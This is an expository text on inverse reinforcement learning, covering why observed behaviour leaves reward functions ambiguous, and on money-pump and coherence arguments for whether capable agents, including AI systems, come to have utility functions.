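Reinforcement learning is a way of training programs to act by giving them numerical rewards. It describes an environment by its states (here, the rooms), the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function attaches a number to each step. The agent is taken to maximise the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots,$$

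where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The observer knows the environment and an optimal policy, and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal, and treats the large number of them as the main difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. For every action $a$,

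$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. For the cat, it reduces to $R_B \geq R_A$.

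A constant reward always satisfies the condition. If every hour is worth 5 whatever the cat does, every policy has value $5/(1-\gamma)$, so every policy is optimal. Requiring the observed policy to be the only optimal one rules out constant rewards, but still allows a reward function under which the kitchen is worth only a millionth more than the hall. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a definite answer, but nothing in the cat's behaviour shows that it is the right one.

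An agent with a constant reward may do anything, including imitate an agent with some other reward, so watching an agent in more environments never rules out a constant reward. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to find the reward only when it isn't constant.

### Potential shaping

Many reward functions that aren't constant also lead to the same behaviour. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

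$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This change is called potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the extra rewards over a history that visits states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If there are finitely many states, the last term shrinks to zero. The total depends only on where the history starts, which the agent can't change, so shaping raises or lowers the value of all its policies by the same amount.

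Take a discount of 0.9 and potentials of 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen. Going from the hall to the kitchen adds $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$. Returning adds $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$. The return comes one step later, so the round trip adds $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Suppose the cat originally gets a reward of 1 for each hour in the kitchen and 0 for each hour in the hall.

| Step | Original reward | Shaping adds | New reward |
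|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | −10 |

With the original rewards, the cat likes being in the kitchen. With the new ones, it likes arriving, gets nothing from staying, and hates leaving. With either set, it goes to the kitchen and stays there.

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case in which every state has the potential $-c/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent can end the process, however, the final state must have a potential of 0 for the sum above to cancel, so adding a constant can change behaviour. For example, an agent that used to finish quickly may take longer if it gets an extra reward for every step. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, treats constant shifts as harmless only when the number of steps is fixed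 or otherwise controlled.

### Noise and a second environment

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which options it prefers, but not by how much. If it sometimes takes a worse action, its choices can also reveal how strong its preferences are, provided the observer knows how its mistakes depend on the difference in utility between the options.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. The bonus is a fixed number $\lambda$ times the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them over the actions. Such an agent takes every action some of the time, and takes better ones more often:

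$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$. If $\lambda = 1$ and the cat in the hall goes to the kitchen 88 per cent of the time and otherwise stays, going is worth about 2 more than staying, because $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$.

The observer still can't tell how much of this 2 comes from the next hour and how much from the hours after it. $Q$ contains both, since it equals the immediate reward $f(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Rearranging the formula gives

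$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Cao and colleagues prove that for any function we choose as $V$, exactly one reward function matches the observed policy. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$, so for these agents, in one environment, the policy determines $f$ except for shaping. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 2 rooms and 2 actions, there are 4 rewards to find but only 2 independent proportions to observe, which leaves one free number per room.

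A second agent with the same rewards but a different discount can help us tell the original rewards from the shaped ones. Suppose we add a study, worth 0.5 an hour and with a potential of 0. At a discount of 0.9, the kitchen is worth 10 and the study 5 to a cat in the hall, under both the original and the shaped rewards. The shaping cancels only at that discount. At 0.99, the original rewards make the kitchen worth 100 and the study 50, but the shaped rewards still give 10 for entering the kitchen and nothing afterwards, so a cat with the shaped rewards would choose the study.

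Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents of the noisy kind under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant if the observer knows $\lambda$. Each environment gives a set of linear equations for the unknown values, and the combined equations must leave only a constant undetermined. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the measured proportions can produce large errors in the rewards.

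Amin and Singh get a similar result for agents that make no mistakes. If the observer can choose how actions lead from state to state, for example by rearranging a mouse's maze, a few environments are enough to find a reward that depends only on the state, to any desired precision. The reward's unit and zero are still undetermined, as with direct questioning. With the noisy agent, the observer can also determine the unit, but only because the observer already knows $\lambda$. Doubling both the rewards and $\lambda$ would leave the agent's behaviour the same.

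One environment can also be enough if the observer knows when the process ends. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for noisy agents in environments without chance, and Cao and colleagues extended it. Suppose the cat leaves the house after two hours. In the last hour it has no future in the house, so the proportions in which it stays or moves give the difference in reward between staying and moving, for each room. In the first hour the proportions also reflect how good it is to start the last hour in each room. The observer subtracts the reward difference already known from the last hour and gets the difference between the rooms.

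This fails for a cat that has to change rooms every hour. Adding $c$ to the reward in the hall and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from the reward in the kitchen never affects its choices. Cao and colleagues therefore require that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that its actions lead to histories that are varied enough.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends these limits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping is also the only ambiguity when there are infinitely many states and actions, apart from changes to rewards in situations the agent has no chance of meeting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that when rewards depend on both state and action, no amount of data from one environment can narrow them down further.

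The lecture note also gives an exact condition for rewards that depend on the state alone. Behaviour determines them up to a constant if and only if constant potentials are the only ones for which

$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s, a]$$

is the same for every action $a$. The noisy cat passes this test. Staying and moving lead to different rooms, so the expression can be equal for both actions only if the rooms have the same potential. If somebody shut the door between the rooms, both actions would lead to the same place and the observer would learn nothing about the cat's tastes.

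Researchers who need a single answer have to supplement the data with an assumption, which is convenient but isn't evidence about the agent. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation, a convention that picks one member of each set of equivalent rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses priors that favour rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are mostly zero.

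For some purposes the observer doesn't need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 result that rewards learned in several environments carry over to new ones if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the observer can't fully determine the rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly looks for a reward that approximately reproduces how one player responds to another. A single observed pair of policies is often not enough to determine that player's exact reward.

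### Separating wants from mistakes

So far the observer has known how the agent turns rewards into actions. The agent either makes no mistakes or makes mistakes that follow a known formula. People's mistakes are more systematic than that. If someone eats cake every evening, they may want cake and be good at getting it, or they may want to lose weight and give in to temptation. They may even hate cake and plan so badly that they always do the opposite of what they want.

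In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner as whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy and has to find a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)$ is that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any $R$ is compatible with the observed policy, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy.

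Watching the cake eater in more environments doesn't reveal its reward. If a planner $p$ with reward $R$ explains its behavior, so does the opposite planner, which treats every reward as its negative, with the reward $-R$. Both pairs produce the same choices in every environment. A helper that relies on the wrong reward can do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

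A scientist would normally respond by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that explains the policy contains enough information to compute it, by applying the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
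2. A short program can turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as a planner that always produces this policy together with a reward of zero everywhere, or a planner that looks only one step ahead together with a reward for doing whatever the policy does. These pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, so they are among the simplest.
3. Changing the sign of both planner and reward takes only a few more instructions, so the sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

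They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are biases.

The argument is not a strict proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and we could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would only build the missing assumption into the language.

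Their solution is to add "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't establish. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. For example, we might plausibly take the cake eater's regret the next morning as a sign that eating the cake was a mistake. But expressing regret is also behaviour, and an observer with no assumptions about how people work could equally conclude that the regret was the mistake.

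### Asking about whole histories

Many systems that learn rewards combine watching with a limited kind of questioning. They show a person two histories, such as two clips of a robot at work, and ask which is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what unlimited amounts of different kinds of data would reveal about the reward. The table leaves out steps that can never occur, about which the data provide no information.

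| What the observer knows | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action without changing their average |
| The exact total reward of every complete history | Shaping with a potential of zero in all starting states |
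| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete histories | The same shaping, and multiplication by a positive number |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Nothing |

The fifth row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction with complete histories as outcomes. It determines the utility of each history, up to a choice of unit and zero point, but not how that utility divides into rewards for single steps. In the cat example, if all histories start in the hall, each history has the same total under the original rewards as under the shaped ones. Even if the cat answered every question about lotteries over complete histories, the observer wouldn't know whether it likes being in the kitchen or arriving there.

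Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes shows how much two histories differ in total reward, while perfect comparisons show only which is better. In this model, the chance of picking the better history rises with this difference according to a formula. At a standard noise level, the person picks the better history 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1, and 88 per cent if it is 2. Skalse and colleagues point out that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and real people are unlikely to follow the formula.

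Most of this ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment, but it can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen or the study with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as 101 for the kitchen and −99 for the study, so a noisy agent's choices can't distinguish them. If the action always leads to the study in a new environment, the observer doesn't know whether the action is worth 1 or −99. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on where a step ends, data with this kind of ambiguity place no limit on an action's expected reward wherever its results have changed.

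### From histories to single steps

Rewards for single steps are a more restrictive description than a utility for each history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that any utility function over histories can become a series of rewards if we count each step's reward as the change in utility it brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by step $t$. The rewards along a history then add up to its utility, apart from a constant. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

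Suppose an agent has one or two drinks and likes variety. Coffee alone has a utility of 0.6, tea alone 0.5, coffee followed by tea 1, and coffee followed by more coffee 0.8. The reward for tea is then 0.5 as a first drink and 0.4 after coffee, while the reward for coffee is 0.6 as a first drink and 0.2 after coffee.

The rewriting isn't unique if the observer knows only how the agent ranks complete days with two drinks, because the utility of a half-finished day can then be any number. If we change the utility of coffee alone from 0.6 to 0, the rewards for coffee followed by tea change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0 and 1, but they still add up to 1. This is potential shaping again, with potentials attached to unfinished histories.

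For each step to have a reward of its own, whatever came before it, the agent's preferences must meet a further condition. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose defence of independence appeared earlier, set out three, each stronger than the one before:

- **Memorylessness.** Putting the same past in front of two possible futures doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The agent that likes variety violates this, because it prefers coffee to tea as a first drink and tea to coffee after a coffee.
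- **Additivity.** The same holds when the two futures are only parts of larger lotteries, with the same probability in each.
- **Path-obliviousness.** Only the starting and final states matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to gymnastics, where the way the athlete performs is the whole point.

Memorylessness leads to rewards through the uniqueness of utility. If the agent ranks futures in the same way with or without step $t$ in front of them, then $u(h)$ and $u(t \cdot h)$ are two utility functions for the same preferences, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

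$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h).$$

The constant $r(t)$ is the reward for the step. The factor $m(t)$ multiplies the utility of everything that follows, like a discount factor that can vary from step to step and exceed 1. Additivity makes $m(t)$ equal to 1, so a history's utility is the sum of its rewards. Under path-obliviousness, the utility is the potential of the final state minus that of the starting state.

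Bowling and colleagues use a single condition that covers the usual ways of adding up rewards. It requires that putting step $t$ in front of two futures $A$ and $B$ shrinks the difference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1. We can state this without mentioning utilities, by means of lotteries:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A.$$

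If $\gamma(t) = 1$, all four probabilities are one half, and the agent must be indifferent to which of the two futures the extra step delays. The agent's preferences thus determine the discount, whereas the observer of the cat had to know it in advance.

In both papers the rewards are unique except for their unit, which seems to contradict the fifth row of the table. The results differ because Bowling and colleagues, like Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, let the observer ask about histories of any length, including a single step. Shaping doesn't cancel in a history that stops early, because the potential of its last state remains in the sum. Suppose the observer asks a cat to compare one hour of moving to the kitchen with one hour of staying in the kitchen. A cat with the original rewards is indifferent, because each option gives 1. A cat with the shaped rewards prefers to move, because moving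 gives 10 and staying gives 0. An observer who only watches a cat that goes on living in the house never sees it make that choice.

An agent that violates memorylessness may satisfy it if its steps are described in more detail. If "tea after coffee" and "tea as a first drink" count as different steps, the agent that likes variety can have a fixed reward for each. If every state includes the whole past, this works for any utility function over histories, but the observer then needs a separate number for every history, so the rewards no longer simplify anything.

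## The view that competent agents come to have a utility function

Policies can violate the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in many ways, often without the observer noticing. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this matters less the more capable the agent is. In their view, an agent that violates the conditions sometimes pays for something it could have kept for free, so it does badly by its own standards, whatever it wants. They therefore expect reflection, training or competition to tend to remove the violations and leave an agent with a utility function.

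This view combines three claims that need different kinds of support:

- **Description.** If an agent's preferences meet the conditions, a utility function describes them. This is the representation theorem, and the earlier proof establishes it.
- **Exploitation.** If an agent's preferences violate the conditions, someone could lead it through a series of choices that leaves it with a sure loss. The support comes from examples of such series, together with assumptions about how the agent chooses.
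- **Selection.** Processes that operate on real agents remove the violations. This is a claim about agents and their surroundings, so it needs evidence about both.

Only the claim about description is a theorem about utility functions. It would still be true if every agent violated the conditions and none were worse off as a result.

### One cent per trade

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. It starts with coffee, and a trader charges one cent for each swap.

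| Trade | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee | water | 1 cent |
| 2 | water | tea | 2 cents |
| 3 | tea | coffee | 3 cents |

In each trade, the agent prefers what it gets to what it gives up. After three trades it has its coffee back and is three cents poorer, and the trader can start again. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) traces the first example of this kind to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, about a professor with cyclic preferences among three job contracts.

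Money stands for anything the agent would rather keep. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. These preferences lead the person to waste time and energy driving in circles, even without a trader.

The pump relies on three assumptions about the agent:

1. It pays for each improvement. If it prefers water to coffee, there must be some fee small enough that it would still rather have the water.
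2. It does not look ahead. It judges each offer as if it were the last.
3. It keeps its preferences through all the trades.

The second assumption is the weakest. Losing to a trader who knows more doesn't show that an agent is irrational, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. But an agent with this knowledge can reason backwards from the last offer. It knows that if it has tea, it will pay to get coffee. Trading its water for tea would therefore leave it with coffee, which it likes less than water, so it will refuse the second trade. The pump fails because the agent makes only the first trade and ends up with water for one cent, which it prefers to the coffee it started with.

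*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) gives a version that works on agents that look ahead. The agent again has a coffee, and the trader announces up to three offers. First, the agent can pay one cent to keep its coffee and end the offers. If it refuses, it can swap the coffee for tea, which also ends the offers. If it refuses again, it can swap the coffee for water.

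The agent would take the water at the last offer. Refusing the tea would therefore leave it with water, and it prefers tea, so it would accept. Refusing to pay the cent would then leave it with tea, and it prefers coffee, even at the cost of a cent. So it pays, although it could have kept the coffee for free by refusing all three offers.

Earlier pumps of this type required the agent to trust its later judgement even after it had made a mistake. This one doesn't, because the series ends as soon as the agent makes a choice that the reasoning recommends. One might object that free coffee was never available to an agent that knows it would take the water. Gustafsson agrees that paying is sensible given the agent's preferences, but says the fault lies in the preferences, which put the free coffee out of reach.

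An agent that drops its cyclic preferences partway through escapes the money pump, contrary to the third assumption. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, since the agent had to give up the preferences that the argument criticizes. He also cites Arkes and colleagues (2016), who found that people do not let themselves be pumped indefinitely. This is some evidence for selection, though a person can stop trading without settling on a consistent preference order.

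### Ties instead of a cycle

Transitivity can fail without any cycle of strict preference, as it did for the agent that notices only differences above one unit. With options at 0, 0.7 and 1.4, it prefers 1.4 to 0 and is indifferent in the other two pairs. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump doesn't cover such cases and so fails to defend transitivity. A trader could move this agent from 1.4 to 0.7, then to 0, and then charge it to return to 1.4. But the agent is indifferent between the options in each of the first two swaps, so it need not accept them.

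Gustafsson's extension of the argument turns the three options into three lotteries. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the lotteries pay out as follows.

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Third | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

If event 1 happens, the agent prefers the result of the first lottery to that of the second. If event 2 or 3 happens, it is indifferent between their results. So it seems the agent should prefer the first lottery to the second. By the same reasoning, it should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. Its preferences then form a cycle, which a trader can exploit.

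This depends on the dominance principle that an agent prefers one lottery to another if the first is at least as good in every event and better in one. The threshold agent need not follow this principle. If the events are equally likely and the agent judges lotteries by their average inner value, all three lotteries average 0.7, so it is indifferent among them and the trader gets nothing.

### A pump for independence

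The agent from an earlier section that squares probabilities has preferences without cycles, but they violate independence. It values tea at 0.64 and a 76 per cent chance of coffee at $0.76^2$, or about 0.58, so it prefers the tea. If we replace each option with a coin flip between that option and certain coffee, the agent's preference reverses. This gives the two lotteries from the earlier test of independence, and the agent values "half coffee, half tea" at 0.73 and an 88 per cent chance of coffee at about 0.77.

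To exploit this, a trader gives the agent a ticket that depends on a coin. Heads pays coffee, and tails pays a 76 per cent chance of coffee. The agent then faces this decision tree:

```
First choice
├── Pay one cent: the ticket stays as it is, with no more offers
└── Refuse: the trader flips the coin
    ├── Heads: coffee
    └── Tails: second choice
        ├── Swap: tea
        └── Keep: a 76 per cent chance of coffee
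```

The agent knows in advance that after tails it would swap its gamble for tea. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing "half coffee, half tea", which it values at 0.73. Paying a cent secures the 88 per cent chance of coffee, which it values at about 0.77, minus whatever a cent is worth to it, so it pays. But it could have had the same chances of coffee for free by refusing to pay and then keeping the gamble after tails.

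An expected-utility agent with a utility of 0.8 for tea would also swap after tails. But refusing is worth 0.9 to that agent and the original ticket only 0.88, so it prefers to have the second choice and won't pay to avoid it.

Gustafsson credits this construction to the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), Hammond starts from how an agent behaves in decision trees. He requires the agent to behave in each part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree. He also requires that the results it chooses depend only on which results are available, not on how the tree arranges the choices. Suppose a coin is flipped, and the agent gets $C$ after heads and chooses $A$ over $B$ after tails. If it had to decide before the flip, the same two lotteries would be available, so it must choose the mixture of $A$ and $C$ over the mixture of $B$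 and $C$, as independence requires. In a later paper, Hammond turns a version of this into an equivalence, in which preferences allow suitable planning exactly when they meet completeness, transitivity, independence and a condition for uncertain states.

The tree works only against agents whose preference reverses when we mix in a third option. Violations also occur when mixing turns a preference into a tie, or a tie into a preference. Gustafsson uses small fees to turn both into reversals. Suppose an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ but ranks the two mixtures equal. If we attach a fee to $A$ too small to change the first preference, the agent will rank the mixture with $A$ slightly below the mixture with $B$, which is a reversal. This step requires that making one possible prize worse always makes a lottery worse, which even cautious agents can accept.

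The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a less formal example in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). Many people prefer \$1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of \$5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of \$5 million to a 50 per cent chance of \$1 million. Each gamble in the second pair is a coin flip between the matching option in the first pair and nothing. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines which option you get if you win the flip. You pay a penny before the flip to move the switch to the \$5 million gamble, and if you win, you pay another penny to move it back. An agent that looked ahead would know it would move the switch back, so it would not pay the first penny. Hammond's and Gustafsson's tree removes this way of avoiding the loss by letting the agent pay to rule out its own later choice.

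### Keeping to a plan

The agent lost a cent in the tree because it expected to take the tea after tails. If it could decide at the start to keep the gamble, and stick to that decision, it would have the 88 per cent chance of coffee without paying the cent. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose book on the subject appeared in 1990, called this resolute choice. A resolute agent follows its plan even where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

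Money pumps rely on an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, under which only the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach affect what it is rational to do. Resolute choice conflicts with this assumption. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects each as a reply to money pumps.

| How the agent keeps to its plan | Gustafsson's objection |
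|---|---|
| It prefers tea after tails but keeps the gamble anyway | The plan secured an 88 per cent chance of coffee, which is no longer on offer, so the agent has no reason left to act against its preference |
| It comes to prefer the gamble when it adopts the plan | If it has to change its preferences to avoid a loss, they were at fault |
| It makes itself unable to take the tea | This is an additional option, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and the tree doesn't include it |
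| It has a separate, higher-level wish to be steadfast | Its preferences should already include everything it cares about |
| It cares whether it keeps to the plan, so tea after breaking the plan is a different outcome from tea | The bare fact of having made a plan is no reason to follow it |
| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart from it | It does prefer the tea, so the plan fails |

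The main disagreement is in the first and fifth rows. A defender of resolute choice can reply that the plan as a whole gave the agent better prospects than having no plan. Gustafsson holds that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but is no reason to follow it after the coin has landed. In the fifth row, he limits what a rational agent may care about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal decision theory.

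The claim about selection depends less on whether resolute choice is rational than on whether it puts the agent at a disadvantage. In this tree it doesn't. The resolute agent pays no fee and gets the lottery it ranked highest at the start, so neither a trader nor a rival gains anything from its violation of independence. It still ranks lotteries by squaring probabilities, so an observer who measured its utilities would mispredict its choices. Resolute choice helps less if the agent's preferences form a cycle. Such an agent can plan to refuse every offer, but it has trouble choosing a plan because it likes each of coffee, tea and water less than one of the others.

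Another objection is that money-pump arguments prove too much, because a trader with infinitely many offers can exploit even an agent that only prefers more money to less. Each offer the agent accepts adds to its winnings, and it may stop at any time, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a fee. An agent that judges each offer separately never stops, so it loses money. Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead can't be rationally required to accept every offer, since it would foresee the loss. He concedes that wherever it stops, it gives up a sure gain. So missing a sure gain can't be enough to make an agent irrational, and the money-pump argument has to rest on exploitation alone.

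### Completeness and continuity

Gustafsson also uses a money pump to argue for completeness, which matters for agents that leave some options unranked. For continuity, he has only what he calls almost a money pump. An agent that puts avoiding thirst before everything else will pay a cent to exchange a 99.9999 per cent chance of coffee for a guaranteed coffee, and would pay the same cent however close to certainty the chance was. A trader can therefore collect the cent with almost no risk of having to supply a drink the agent would otherwise have missed.

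But in return for its cent, the agent removes a real risk of going without a drink. Gustafsson mentions a rule of this kind that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, and that no pump can lead to a sure loss. He still finds it compelling that a rational agent would not pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in probability. One possible defence is that the agent's preference is infinitely strong. Gustafsson replies that it should then pay any finite price for such a change, which seems fanatical, though he allows that an infinitely strong preference may justify this. An agent can therefore be safe from sure losses and still have preferences that no single utility function represents, which leaves a gap in the claim about exploitation.

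### Who would remove the violations

A possible loss changes an agent only if something responds to it. Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving AI systems will be driven to represent their goals as utility functions and to approximate rational economic behaviour. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. In the talk based on this paper, he compares three sources of pressure: markets, evolution and self-improvement. In a market, other agents gain by finding an agent's inconsistencies and taking its money. In evolution, competing species exploit inconsistencies too. These two pressures remove only the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every weakness, including those no rival has found, and remove them all if this doesn't take too many resources.

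Omohundro's premise is that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Money-pump arguments support this only with further assumptions, and they don't quite support it for the continuity axiom. The claim that an exploitable agent will repair itself also assumes that it already has goals, understands its own workings and can change them safely.

Yudkowsky's argument rests mainly on waste, which can occur without a trader or rival to exploit the agent. He imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If Robert spends \$1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a \$100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could reverse both decisions, save two more lives and have \$900,000 left. Once he has made every such improvement, an observer can find a price per life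 such that he buys whatever costs less per life and turns down whatever costs more, apart from options too large for his remaining budget. Robert may never have thought of such a price, and may find the idea offensive.

This example yields a rate of exchange between money and lives but involves no uncertainty. For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky refers to a large family of theorems, particularly Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. As he describes it, any rule for acting on observations that doesn't correspond to Bayesian updating from some starting probabilities is strictly worse than one that does. He calls his own examples intuitive arguments for such theorems rather than proofs. He also accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. He therefore claims only that if humans can't detect any way in which a very capable system wastes resources, it will look to them as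 if it has a utility function.

### A force of unknown strength

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, states the claim about selection most carefully. She argues that agents have an incentive to become more consistent, though logic doesn't guarantee that they will. The agent may respond to this incentive by reforming its own preferences, but the incentive can also act through whoever designs or trains the agent, or through competition with more consistent agents.

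Grace's main example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It then upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally saves \$1 by agreeing that the user will only go in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for a membership that is no better than the \$5 one. An observer could invent a utility function that makes all three choices ideal, which is the core of Rohin Shah's objection that such arguments rule out no behaviour. Grace replies that the assistant's actual motives matter. If it wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it still has a reason to change by its own standards.

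She expects such changes to be small. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes as worth fifteen is more likely to settle on a figure such as twelve than to start valuing some particular sequence of trades. It should also pursue its goals more effectively, because it stops working against itself.

A money pump doesn't determine which preference the agent should give up. An agent with a cycle among three pizza toppings can adopt any of six strict orders, as Yudkowsky notes, and each would protect it from the pump equally well. The utilities an observer measures afterward therefore depend partly on which order the agent adopted, and aren't a record of what it wanted before.

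AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page that Grace also wrote, lists what has to be true before the threat of losses changes an agent from within:

- The agent can detect the inconsistency, which may be spread across many preferences.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The agent responds by becoming consistent. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it approved of every trade.
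- The agent can alter its own preferences.

Each of these can fail. An inconsistency that costs a cent a year may never be worth the effort of finding, and according to the page, the pressure may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace observes that people still make inconsistent choices between gambles like those with the \$1 million and \$5 million prizes, after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She adds that a computer program may be much easier to reform, and that other pressures may have favoured some inconsistency in humans, for example because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

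Grace and Shah largely agreed on where the force applies when they discussed her essay on LessWrong. It can make an agent that weakly has goals, such as one with flickering and conflicting urges, pursue goals consistently, but it can't give goals to a system that has none, however intelligent. The claim that advanced AI will have goals at all therefore needs a separate argument.

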